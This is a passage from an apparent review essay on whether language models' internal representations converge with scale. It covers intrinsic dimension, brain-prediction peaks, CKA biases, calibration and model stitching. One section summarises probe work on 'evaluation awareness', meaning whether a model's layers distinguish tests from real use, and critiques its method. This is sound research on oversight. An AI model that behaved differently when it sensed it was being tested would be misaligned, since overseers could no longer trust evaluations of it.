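where rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The factor is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. An estimator can work backwards from the observed ratios to d.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of five models (OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B). They used the last token's vector from tens of thousands of 20-word passages, drawn from books, Wikipedia and a general text collection. Each vector had 4,096 components, but the intrinsic dimension was in the tens. In four of the models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT it was high later, at about layers 17 to 23.

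The peak seems to reflect learned processing of language. It grew during Pythia's training and largely disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words. Around the peak, a passage's nearest neighbours were often passages that had been far from it in the input layer, so the model was no longer grouping passages by their surface form. Classifiers for syntax and meaning also began to do fairly well there.

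Intrinsic dimension describes a single representation, so it does not measure agreement. But Cheng and colleagues also computed II between models and found that different models' layers at the intrinsic-dimension peak predicted one another. The peak's position may therefore be a rough guide to where models agree.

Cheng and colleagues found that models in which the peak began earlier were better at predicting text. This is weak evidence that the peak comes earlier in larger models, though it is often taken to support that claim. All five models have 32 layers and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the differences in quality came from data and design. With only five models, a strong correlation can also depend heavily on one of them, and OPT's peak was far later than the others. The researchers also found a peak in a smaller and a larger Pythia model, which shows that the peak exists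 outside the 7-billion range but not that it moves with size.

### Layers that predict the brain

The clearest trend with size comes from comparisons with human brains. Neuroscientists recorded electrical activity from electrodes in ten epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They gave a transcript to language models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2), with 82 million to 70 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the signal at each of 160 electrodes, and tested it on a part of the podcast not used for fitting.

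The layer that best predicted brain activity came at an earlier relative depth in larger models. This depth fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, at a different rate in each model family. To separate size from training data, the researchers also compared four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, predicted brain activity best about three-quarters of the way through its layers. In the largest, with 20 billion, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter.

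This shift nearly disappears when depth is counted in layers rather than as a fraction of the model. Three-quarters of the way through the smallest model's 12 layers is layer 9, and a quarter of the way through the largest model's 44 is layer 11. Both models may need about the same number of layers to build whatever predicts the brain, after which the larger one has many more layers left. The comparison is imperfect because the 20-billion-parameter model also has a somewhat different design from the other three.

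Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, connected the brain peak to intrinsic dimension. They used brain scans of two people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and electrode recordings from nine patients who heard a 30-minute podcast. The podcast recordings are probably largely the same ones, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. In three OPT models (125 million to 13 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion), the layer that best predicted brain activity was always between 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

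Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also tended to predict brain responses better. The rank correlation across layers was between 0.82 and 0.97 in every case except the smallest Pythia model with brain scans, where it was 0.49 and not statistically significant. In Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension and the prediction of brain scans both peaked at layer 13 of 32, and the prediction of electrode signals peaked at layer 12. When Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello trained models further to predict brain responses, intrinsic dimension rose too, which makes it less likely that the peaks are close together by coincidence.

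A related paper, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), reports that models of several sizes change sharply from building abstract features to predicting the next word, though the change is more gradual in Pythia. The exact depth of a change is less meaningful when the change is gradual.

How well a model predicts brain activity is a form of agreement between two representations. But the prediction runs only from model to brain, and the brain data is a noisy recording from a small part of the brain. The layer that best predicts a brain may therefore not be the one that best predicts another language model. Wider vectors also give a linear map more features to use, which complicates comparisons of the peak's height.

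The depth of strongest agreement also depends on the human signal used. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* compared next-word probabilities from different layers with several measurements of people reading. Earlier layers corresponded more closely to a fast measure, how long the eyes rest on a word, and later layers to slower signals such as the N400, a brain response that is larger for unexpected words.

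That study also found that the internal layers of larger models fit human reading at least as well as those of smaller ones. Earlier work had compared only the final layers and concluded that larger models fit less well. Measuring agreement between models at one fixed relative depth can mislead in the same way. If the peak moves, the change in position can look like a change in the strength of agreement.

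### Can a layer tell a test from real use?

A much larger shift appears in work on whether models represent that someone is testing them. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used linear probes on 11 models from three families. A linear probe reads information from a layer by projecting its vectors onto a single direction. Manek computed the direction from 203 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair labelled as an evaluation and the other as real use, by subtracting the average activation for one label from the average for the other. Manek then scored 400 other texts, half of each kind, by averaging the projections of all their tokens.

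The result for each layer is an AUROC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Manek recorded the layer with the highest value:

| Model | Relative depth of peak | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.330 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.960 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.970 | 0.792 |
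| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.430 | 0.694 |

In Qwen 2.5, the depth of strongest agreement moves from the last layers to the first as models grow from 1.5 billion parameters upwards. The largest Gemma 2 model also has the earliest peak in its family. Qwen 2.5 0.5B is an exception, since it is the smallest in its family but peaks in the first half. Llama 3.2 shows no such shift, but Manek had only two closely spaced sizes and treats that family as a contrast.

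Manek tentatively suggests that small models pick up local cues that become separable only after much processing, while large ones represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. His own definitions make this hard to accept for the 14B model. He read the residual stream just before each layer and counted layers from 1, so in a 48-layer model a relative depth of 0.021 is the input to the first layer, which holds only the tokens' embeddings. The average of those embeddings depends only on which tokens a text contains and how often, so the probe was separating the two kinds of text by their vocabulary.

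Small models receive the same vocabulary as large ones, so the early peak in the large Qwen models may mean that their later layers separate the texts less well along this particular direction, not that their early layers have learned something new. The 3B model has the highest AUROC in the family, at a late layer.

The position of the peak in Gemma 2 27B is uncertain for another reason. With 200 texts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe would vary by chance by about 0.03 either side of 0.5. The model's peak is only 0.586 and is the highest of 46 layers, so small fluctuations could easily have put it at a different layer.

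A probe peak marks the layer where one kind of classifier can most easily read one distinction, so even a reliable peak would not measure agreement between layers. Manek notes that the information may be present at other layers in a form the probe cannot read. The peak also does not show where the model uses the information. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B had the strongest probe results in their family, but when Manek asked the models directly whether a text was a test, they were right slightly less than half the time.

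### Narrow models and their last layers

Other studies examine how far a layer's arrangement of inputs serves the model's own predictions. A model multiplies its final residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every token. Some directions in the stream affect these scores strongly, while others barely affect them. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, introduced a measure of whether the distances between a layer's vectors line up more with the directions that strongly affect the scores than with random sets of the same number of directions.

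Xu applied it to seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to three models from other families. The intermediate layers of every model showed clear alignment. In Pythia models with widths up to 1,024, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even while the models' predictions kept improving. In models with widths of 2,048 or more, the late layers kept it throughout training.

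Depth alone can't explain why some models kept the alignment and others lost it. Pythia-410M, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, lost it, while Pythia-1B, with only 16 layers and a width of 2,048, kept it. Width and parameter count both increase between these two models, so either could be responsible, and no model in the family has an intermediate width.

Xu traced the loss of alignment to a few dominant directions that had moved away from those the unembedding uses. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so the underlying structure was still present but masked. This resembles the block structure in image classifiers, where one strong direction also dominated comparisons between many layers.

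In November 2026 Xu published a rewritten version of the paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. It ranks directions in the state after the last layer by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. In ten models, changes along the 5 per cent of directions it amplifies least moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

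The reason is that most token scores are irrelevant to a prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", only a few tokens such as "cup" and "glass" are likely, and a small change in the gap between their scores can decide which ranks first. Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one score by a small ε and lowering the other by ε moves the scores a squared distance of 2ε². The same change to two very unlikely words has the same squared distance but almost no effect on the prediction.

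In the ten models, the weakest directions held 1.5 to 6.6 times their share of the variance just before the last layer. Variance that has moved away from the directions the unembedding amplifies most may therefore still help the model choose between likely words. If so, the late layers of the narrow models may be more useful for prediction than the original measure suggested.

The measure relates a layer to its own model's output, so two models could both score highly while arranging sentences differently. If we still treat alignment with prediction as having a peak, the peak moves in the opposite direction from the brain results, since alignment fades before the last layer in narrow models and lasts to the end in wide ones.

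### Transitions that keep their place

Hu and colleagues, however, found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes pass from early to late processing at a similar relative depth. On grade-school mathematics, layers' updates switched from erasing features to strengthening them at roughly 0.7 of the model's depth. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how an everyday situation continues, the switch came between 0.58 and 0.69. The choice of text moved this point at least as much as model size did. In the 1.5B model, it was at 0.61 on HellaSwag and 0.75 on mathematics.

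They also replaced a token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the model's answer changed. The replacement had a large effect early in the network and a much smaller one in the second half. The effect began to decline at about the same relative depth in models of different sizes.

The turn to strengthening happens at roughly the same relative depth across models, but predictions tend to settle at a later relative depth as models get deeper. On the mathematics problems, the gap between intermediate and final predictions fell below half its maximum with 5, 2, 6 and 5 layers left in models of 28, 28, 48 and 64 layers, which is closer to a constant number of layers than a constant fraction.

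In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found the same mixture in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every layer, they fitted a linear correction that lets the unembedding predict the next token from that layer. They then measured how much the directions each correction used most overlapped with those of the next layer's correction. The overlap rose through the first layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and fell near the end. They used the bends in this curve to divide each model into three phases, which on average took up 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers.

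These shares change as models get deeper. In Qwen2.5, each additional layer lengthened the first phase by 0.11 layers and the middle phase by 0.89, and did not lengthen the last phase. In OLMo 2, the figures were 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11. Most of the extra layers in deeper models are therefore in the middle phase, where, according to Lombardo and colleagues, models narrow down a set of candidate tokens.

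The phase boundaries are uncertain by one to three layers, and the researchers smoothed each curve over a few layers before looking for bends, which could blur short phases at the ends. But a last phase of 5 layers in a 28-layer model would have to grow to more than 11 layers in a 64-layer model to keep the same share of the depth, and an error of three layers wouldn't hide that growth.

### How layers can match while a peak moves

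Csordás and colleagues found that layers at equal relative depth in two Qwen2.5 models match only approximately. A peak that depends only on the representation could therefore sit at different relative depths in the two models. A perfect match at every relative depth would rule this out.

The growth rates for Qwen2.5 give a rough idea of how far the phase boundaries could move. Suppose the first phase takes 6 layers of a 28-layer model and the last takes 5. At those rates, a 48-layer model would have a first phase of about 8 layers and a last phase of 5. Its middle phase would begin at a relative depth of 0.17 instead of 0.21 and end at 0.90 instead of 0.82. Neighbouring layers are so alike that differences of 0.04 or 0.08 could easily fail to show up in a map between the two models. Over the whole network, the best matches would still lie close to equal relative depth.

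A peak near the start of the middle phase would then move earlier in relative depth, one near the end would move later, and one at the centre would hardly move. This fits much of the evidence. The brain peak in GPT-Neo stayed at about the same layer number, so it moved earlier in relative depth. The point where Qwen2.5's predictions settle stayed at about the same distance from the end, so it moved later. The II minimum, which lies near the middle in DeepSeek-V3, shifted only slightly, roughly as we would expect from a peak tied to neither end. Wolfram and Schein's comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B also fits, since the two models' early layers matched almost one to one.

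Uneven stretching cannot explain every shift. The 1.5B and 7B models of Qwen2.5 both have 28 layers, so any shift in absolute depth between them is also a shift in relative depth. On the mathematics problems, their updates switched to strengthening at the same layer, but Manek's probe peaked at a relative depth of 0.96 in one and 0.56 in the other. A match between whole representations mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, whereas a probe follows a single direction that may carry very little of it. Two models' layers can therefore correspond closely even when a particular distinction is easiest to read at quite different depths.

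## Could the rise with size come from the way it is measured?

Part of the rise probably comes from the way it is measured. Ordinary CKA gives wide representations a positive score even when they are unrelated, and searching for the best-matching layers favours deep models, so both effects tend to grow with model size. They affect neighbour overlap much less. Its rise with size remains after the usual corrections, although the rise can still depend on how researchers prepare the vectors.

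### Width and chance agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, analyses both effects. Width has an effect because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. If two unrelated models each give every input a random high-dimensional vector, both tables of pairwise similarities have large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. CKA compares the tables entry by entry, so it is high. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which each input resembles only itself and CKA is exactly 1.

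The null baseline is the score that remains after one shuffles the inputs of one model, so that sentence 3 in the first model lines up with, say, sentence 712 in the second. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues give its average value for CKA:

null CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (N − 1)

The effective dimension D of a representation measures how many directions its variance spreads over. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, then D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². D is 50 if the variance is split equally among 50 directions, and close to 1 if a single direction has nearly all of it.

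With the 1,024 inputs of the original PRH comparison, the CKA expected by chance between two representations of effective dimension 50 is 50/1,023, or 0.05. At an effective dimension of 300, it is 0.29. CKA could therefore rise from 0.05 to 0.29 between a small pair of models and a large pair without any real agreement in either. For mKNN with ten neighbours, the chance level stays at 0.01 whatever the dimension.

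Width only sets an upper limit on D. Noise spread evenly over d components has a null CKA of about d/(d + N), where N is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.50 at a width of 1,024 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Trained transformers concentrate much of their variance in a few directions, so their baselines can be far lower than those of noise at the same width. But when Gröger and colleagues tested vision models from two families on the same 1,024 images, the correction that CKA needed still rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (a correlation of 0.88).

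Real agreement doesn't remove the inflation. For evenly spread vectors with a true CKA of c and a null baseline of b, the measured value is about

measured CKA = b + c(1 − b)

A true CKA of 0.25 would give an estimate of about 0.63 at a width of 1,024 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096. The estimate would therefore rise steeply with model size even though the true CKA stayed the same.

One simple remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal of each similarity table, where each input is compared with itself. Its average under shuffling is 0 at any dimension, and with 1,024 inputs a single shuffle typically differs from 0 by only about 0.0014. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to the vectors raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports that blocks of GPT-2 Small with random weights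 had an ordinary CKA of 0.98 with trained blocks of GPT-2 Large, because the self-similarities were so much larger than the other entries.

The other remedy is to use more inputs. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared two 24-layer models of different sizes using 16,000 tokens per layer, and the ordinary and debiased scores for layers at the same position both averaged 0.898. With that many inputs, the formula above gives a baseline of only 0.02 even for an effective dimension of 300. The width effect is therefore a serious problem for ordinary CKA on about a thousand sentences but a minor one with far more data points. Brown and colleagues used a bias-corrected CKA to compare Pythia models, so the width effect shouldn't explain the similarities they found.

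CKA remains imprecise with either remedy. In the same comparison, layers from about the 4th to the 22nd all had a CKA close to 1 with one another, and only 3 of the 24 layers matched best with the layer at the same position, with or without debiasing.

### Depth and the best pair of layers

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Many studies do the same because nobody knows in advance which layers will agree best. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2.

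Neighbouring layers are alike, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score than there are layer pairs. But Gröger and colleagues showed that the effect exists, using pairs of artificial models made of pure noise, with 2 to 128 layers each. The highest CKA was systematically greater in the deeper models.

Searching many pairs of layers for the best score inflates mKNN very little on 1,024 inputs. Unrelated pairs score 0.01 on average and vary by roughly 0.001, so the best of a thousand would score about 0.013. CKA is more vulnerable because its chance baseline differs from layer to layer. The search can pick a pair that scores highly only because both layers have a high effective dimension, and a deeper model may have more such layers.

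### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose one correction for both effects. They shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle at every layer, recompute the score for all pairs of layers and keep the highest. After repeating this several hundred times, they take as a threshold τ the value that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

calibrated = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

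A score of 1 stays at 1, and any score that shuffling could easily produce becomes 0. For a single pair of layers with evenly spread vectors, τ is close to the baseline b, so the formula returns almost exactly the true CKA.

They applied this to the PRH's own test, with 12 language models, 17 vision models and the same 1,024 pictures and captions. For each measure they calculated how closely the score followed the language models' capability:

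| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The rise with size largely disappeared for CKA but remained for neighbour overlap. Under both measures, all 204 pairs of models still agreed significantly more than chance. A correlation of 0.45 is also well above zero.

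Another of their tests used a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs extremely close together. Its raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than scores from shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

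### When the correction removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues object to calibrating the maximum score because the threshold follows the highest baseline anywhere in the two models, which need not belong to the layers with the highest observed score. Suppose the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.05, while another pair has a CKA of 0.35 and a baseline of 0.29. Corrected by its own baseline, the best pair would score 0.37. Calibrating the maximum uses a baseline of about 0.29 instead, which lowers the score to 0.15. If larger models contain layers of higher effective dimension, this over-correction grows with size and can cancel or reverse a real trend.

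To test this, they measured how CKA with the vision models changed with size in four language-model families, as a rank correlation in which 1 means that every step up in size raised the score:

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
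| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after accounting for the threshold. In the other three families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. Shi and colleagues predicted the thresholds for LLaMA-1, OpenLLaMA and Pythia from the features of single models, before comparing any two. This is good evidence that they have identified what determines the threshold.

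The figures for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are weaker evidence than they appear. Each family has only three sizes, which can fall in six orders, so no result there could have a p-value below 1/6. The over-correction isn't the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues expected the LLaMA-1 trend to stay positive when they calibrated every pair of layers by its own baseline before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88.

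At layers fixed in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its size trend in all four families. This held with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, which cuts off extreme values and then scales each vector to length 1. With scaling alone, the trends for BLOOMZ at mid depth reversed. Calibrated CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, meaning that agreement fell at every step up in size, and mKNN went from 0.84 to −0.92. A likely cause is the few very large components common in transformers, which can dominate distances as easily as inner products when they are not cut off. This result is from one family at one depth, but it shows that the trend in a neighbour measure can also reverse for the same models when the preprocessing changes.

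The two groups got different results for debiased CKA. Calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' study, but changed its trend by at most 0.06 in the model families Shi and colleagues studied. The smaller change is easier to explain, because debiased CKA already has a baseline of 0 at every pair of layers, so calibrating by shuffling should subtract little.

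All these trends come from comparing language models with vision models. They show whether a larger language model arranges captions more like a vision model arranges pictures, which is only indirect evidence about whether the layers of large and small Pythia models predict each other. The trends may not hold for Pythia layers, but the measures would have the same faults there, because those faults arise in any comparison of wide vectors.

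Two results from language models alone are fairly safe from both effects. Murphy and Brostow corrected their scores for chance and still found a modest rise in agreement with size. Acevedo and colleagues used II, which is close to 1 for unrelated representations of any width. With 1,000 sentences, chance changes that value by only about 0.02, so even a search over 60 layers could not produce a low II between unrelated representations.

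### How many inputs?

The number of inputs also changes what mKNN measures. With few inputs, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing else in the collection is close. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions on much larger collections. According to the blog post *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, the share of inputs with the same single nearest neighbour in both models fell from about 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to about 0.001 among 15 million. Koepke and colleagues take the drop as a sign that vision and language models share only a coarse structure.

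Shi and colleagues argue that, with k fixed, mKNN compares models at a finer scale as the collection grows, which makes the test much stricter. The ten nearest of 256 pictures are the nearest 4 per cent, while the ten nearest of 16,384 are the nearest 0.06 per cent. Across collections between these two sizes, they found that the median mKNN for pairs of a vision and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 with k fixed, but stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the collection.

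These two readings seem compatible. If models agree on the nearest 1 per cent of a collection but not on the nearest 0.01 per cent, their common structure is coarse, and a fixed k will show this only as the collection grows. The overlap also falls much more slowly than it would if agreement were due to chance. Among 15 million pairs, the probability that two models share a nearest neighbour by chance is less than one in ten million, so an overlap of 0.001 is thousands of times higher than chance.

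For models within one family this problem may be small. Shi and colleagues included four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seeds, and the overlap between them hardly changed as the number of inputs grew. At the typical rate of decline, a 64-fold increase in inputs would lower the score by about 4 per cent. The blog post reports that agreement between two language models of different sizes was also stable as the collection grew.

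The size trend can also depend on the number of neighbours compared. In Gröger and colleagues' data, overlap rose clearly with capability for 10 neighbours out of 1,024, but for 100 neighbours it levelled off among the larger models. Two studies that use the same number of neighbours on collections of different sizes may therefore report different trends for the same models.

### Spanning trees

If only neighbour measures still rise with size, agreement might be growing only in small neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes this. Unlike mKNN, CKA covers the whole collection and uses distances, so the paper introduces a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

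The score is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For N inputs the tree has N − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models' trees have in common. In the earlier example, the four inputs are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one representation and at 0, 1, 3 and 4.5 in the other. Both trees link A to B, B to C and C to D, so they agree completely, even though C's nearest neighbour is B in the first representation and D in the second.

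On the same 204 pairs of language and vision models, tree overlap generally rose with capability, both before and after calibration. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN, so it may measure much the same thing.

Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it and removing a longer one would make the tree shorter. In their data, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees had in common, so only the remaining eighth or so can be evidence of convergence beyond the neighbourhood. Agreement on these other links was above chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grew with size.

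You and colleagues also tested distances directly. They kept the same neighbours and links but reduced the weight of each one according to how much the two models disagreed about its length, after putting both models on a common scale:

weight = exp(−|ln(length in X / length in Y)| / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance they chose, unrelated to the calibration threshold. Neighbour overlap kept 86 per cent of its value at a tolerance of 1, 39 per cent at 0.1 and 6 per cent at 0.01, and its rise with capability flattened as τ decreased. Tree overlap behaved almost identically.

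The strictest settings require two models to agree very closely on the length of a link. If the models differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.39 at a tolerance of 0.1 and for less than 0.0001 at a tolerance of 0.01. Few people would expect a vision model and a language model to agree on distances to within 1 per cent, so the results at moderate tolerances are more informative.

CKA might miss agreement between two models if one stretches the other's distances unevenly but keeps their order. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting one model's distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never falls. The curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the difference. These models therefore differ mostly in which inputs they place closer together, and a more flexible measure of distance would not remove that disagreement.

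### Models that have learned nothing

Shuffling removes only the agreement that would appear even with mismatched inputs. Two networks of similar design can also agree because they are given the same text, and measuring that agreement requires a comparison with untrained models.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison for 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.864 when they were untrained and only 0.612 when they were trained. Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and training makes them less so, the opposite of what one would expect from the PRH.

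The CKA figures alone could mislead, because the paper describes no correction for bias and many of the models have more components than there were inputs. With 800 inputs, two unrelated sets of random noise with 4,096 components each would have a CKA of about 0.84. Training concentrates variance in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline and could by itself make trained models score lower. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and the overlap expected by chance, with five neighbours out of 800, is only 0.006.

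Two untrained transformers can plausibly agree this well. With random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over the preceding tokens, so the last token's vector is partly an average over the whole text. Texts that share many words therefore get similar vectors in any such network. Training may replace this crude agreement with something less uniform but more useful.

The averages also hide large differences between layers. Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Before that point, the trained models had a CKA of 0.875, about the same as the untrained ones. After it, their CKA was 0.274. So the lower overall average for trained models may come mostly from their later layers.

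Usama and Chang averaged over all pairs of models, so neither figure shows how agreement changes with size. If untrained models also become more alike as they grow, some of the rise among trained models is not caused by learning. If agreement among untrained models is the same at every size, it changes the zero point but not the trend.

### More components, better predictions

A study of human data tested both trained and untrained models across a range of sizes. Larger models have tended to predict reading times and brain scans better, but their wider vectors also give the fitted linear map more components, which can improve the fit even if the extra components are meaningless.

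Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly...*, using Pythia models whose vectors had from 512 to 5,120 components. They fitted maps from layers at four relative depths to three sets of reading times and two of brain scans, then scored the maps on held-out data. On four of the five data sets, larger untrained models predicted the human data better than smaller untrained models at every depth.

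An untrained network can do this because its vectors carry a jumbled record of the preceding words. A wider network records those words in more combinations, and the fitted map can use whichever ones happen to help. Lin and colleagues therefore subtracted the untrained model's score from the trained model's score at each size. The difference shrank as models grew, and the decrease was significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of data set and depth. On three data sets, the difference reached zero at a few billion parameters.

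Large trained models generally predicted people better than small ones in absolute terms, but training added less and less over an untrained model of the same width. This gain might have shrunk because trained and untrained models were both approaching a ceiling set by noise in the human data, but nearly all the scores were below that ceiling on the two data sets where Lin and colleagues could estimate it.

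Subtracting the untrained correlation from the trained one can understate the effect of training. If the trained and untrained vectors predict the same part of the human data for different reasons, the subtraction attributes that part to width. Lin and colleagues mention earlier researchers who used another control, selecting the same number of units from every model, and found that larger models predicted brain data neither better nor worse. The subtraction gives a falling trend instead, so neither control leaves a rise with size.

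The same caution applies to linear maps between language models. A large model's layer may predict a small model's layer better than the reverse because it contains more of what the small one represents, or only because it has more components to combine.

### A comparison within one family

To test whether the representations of Pythia models become more similar to one another as the models get larger, a researcher could use several thousand separate texts. This would keep the null CKA (the value expected by chance) low, and debiased CKA would remove most of what remained. Using many tokens from a few texts would be worse because tokens from the same passage are not independent. The researcher would then have to estimate the null CKA by shuffling whole passages, since shuffling single tokens makes it look lower than it is.

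Researchers should choose the layers before they see the scores, for instance at three fixed relative depths. The best depth may change with model size, so a search is sometimes unavoidable. They can then choose the best pair of layers on half of the texts and report its score on the other half, along with that pair's baseline. This avoids both a score inflated by lucky selection and the over-correction that Shi and colleagues describe.

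For neighbour overlap, k should stay the same fraction of the collection, and testing at least two fractions would show whether the trend holds for both close and distant neighbours. Every score should also be reported with and without the cut on extreme values, given what happened in BLOOMZ. A linear map needs the same number of input components at every model size. Keeping only the top 512 principal components of each layer would ensure this, since 512 is the full width of Pythia-70M.

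Finally, the whole procedure should be repeated on untrained models of the same sizes, and on several seeds per size where they exist. If agreement rose with size among the trained models but not the untrained ones, the rise would be hard to attribute to width, depth or the text. Testing the untrained models would take little extra work, because the Pythia suite includes each model's weights from before its first training step.

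## Can one model use another model's representations?

One language model can often use another's representation to recall simple facts after only a rotation and a change of scale. Results on harder tasks are mixed, and the tests so far do not show that this works better between larger models.

Even a well-corrected similarity score can't establish that two representations are interchangeable. A direction with little variance hardly affects CKA, yet a later layer may depend on it, for example to tell whether a sentence is negated. A low score can mislead too. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that adding 1,000 components of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although later layers could ignore the noise.

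A functional test avoids both problems. Researchers take a representation from one model (the donor), convert it with a simple map, put it into another model (the recipient) and check whether the recipient's output is right.

### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the first version of this test, model stitching, in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues developed it into a general way of comparing networks. They join the early layers of network B to the later layers of network A, freeze both, and train only a simple connecting layer s, such as a linear map. The score is a penalty:

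penalty = min_s loss(B's early layers → s → A's later layers) − loss(A)

A penalty of 0 means A's later layers work as well with B's representation as with A's own, and a negative penalty means they work better. The connecting layer must be simple, because a powerful one could make up for what B's representation lacks. When Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

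Image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds could use each other's early layers with error rising by at most about 3 percentage points. In one comparison between a network trained on labels and one that had learned its representation without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but error never rose by more than 3 points.

Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but the narrower network's early layers did not improve the wider one. A similar pattern held when one network had trained on more images or for longer. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was 0.7 to 0.9, but these scores don't show which network was better.

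Stitching has its own weakness, which is that high accuracy may not mean the two layers have similar representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitched image classifiers could be highly accurate even when the donor's layer came much later in its network than the recipient's layer did. They suspect that the connecting layer had found some other representation that happened to produce similar results. This can happen when the connecting layer is trained on the recipient's final accuracy. A stricter procedure trains it to reproduce the recipient's own vectors, then checks the output.

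### Small and large members of one family

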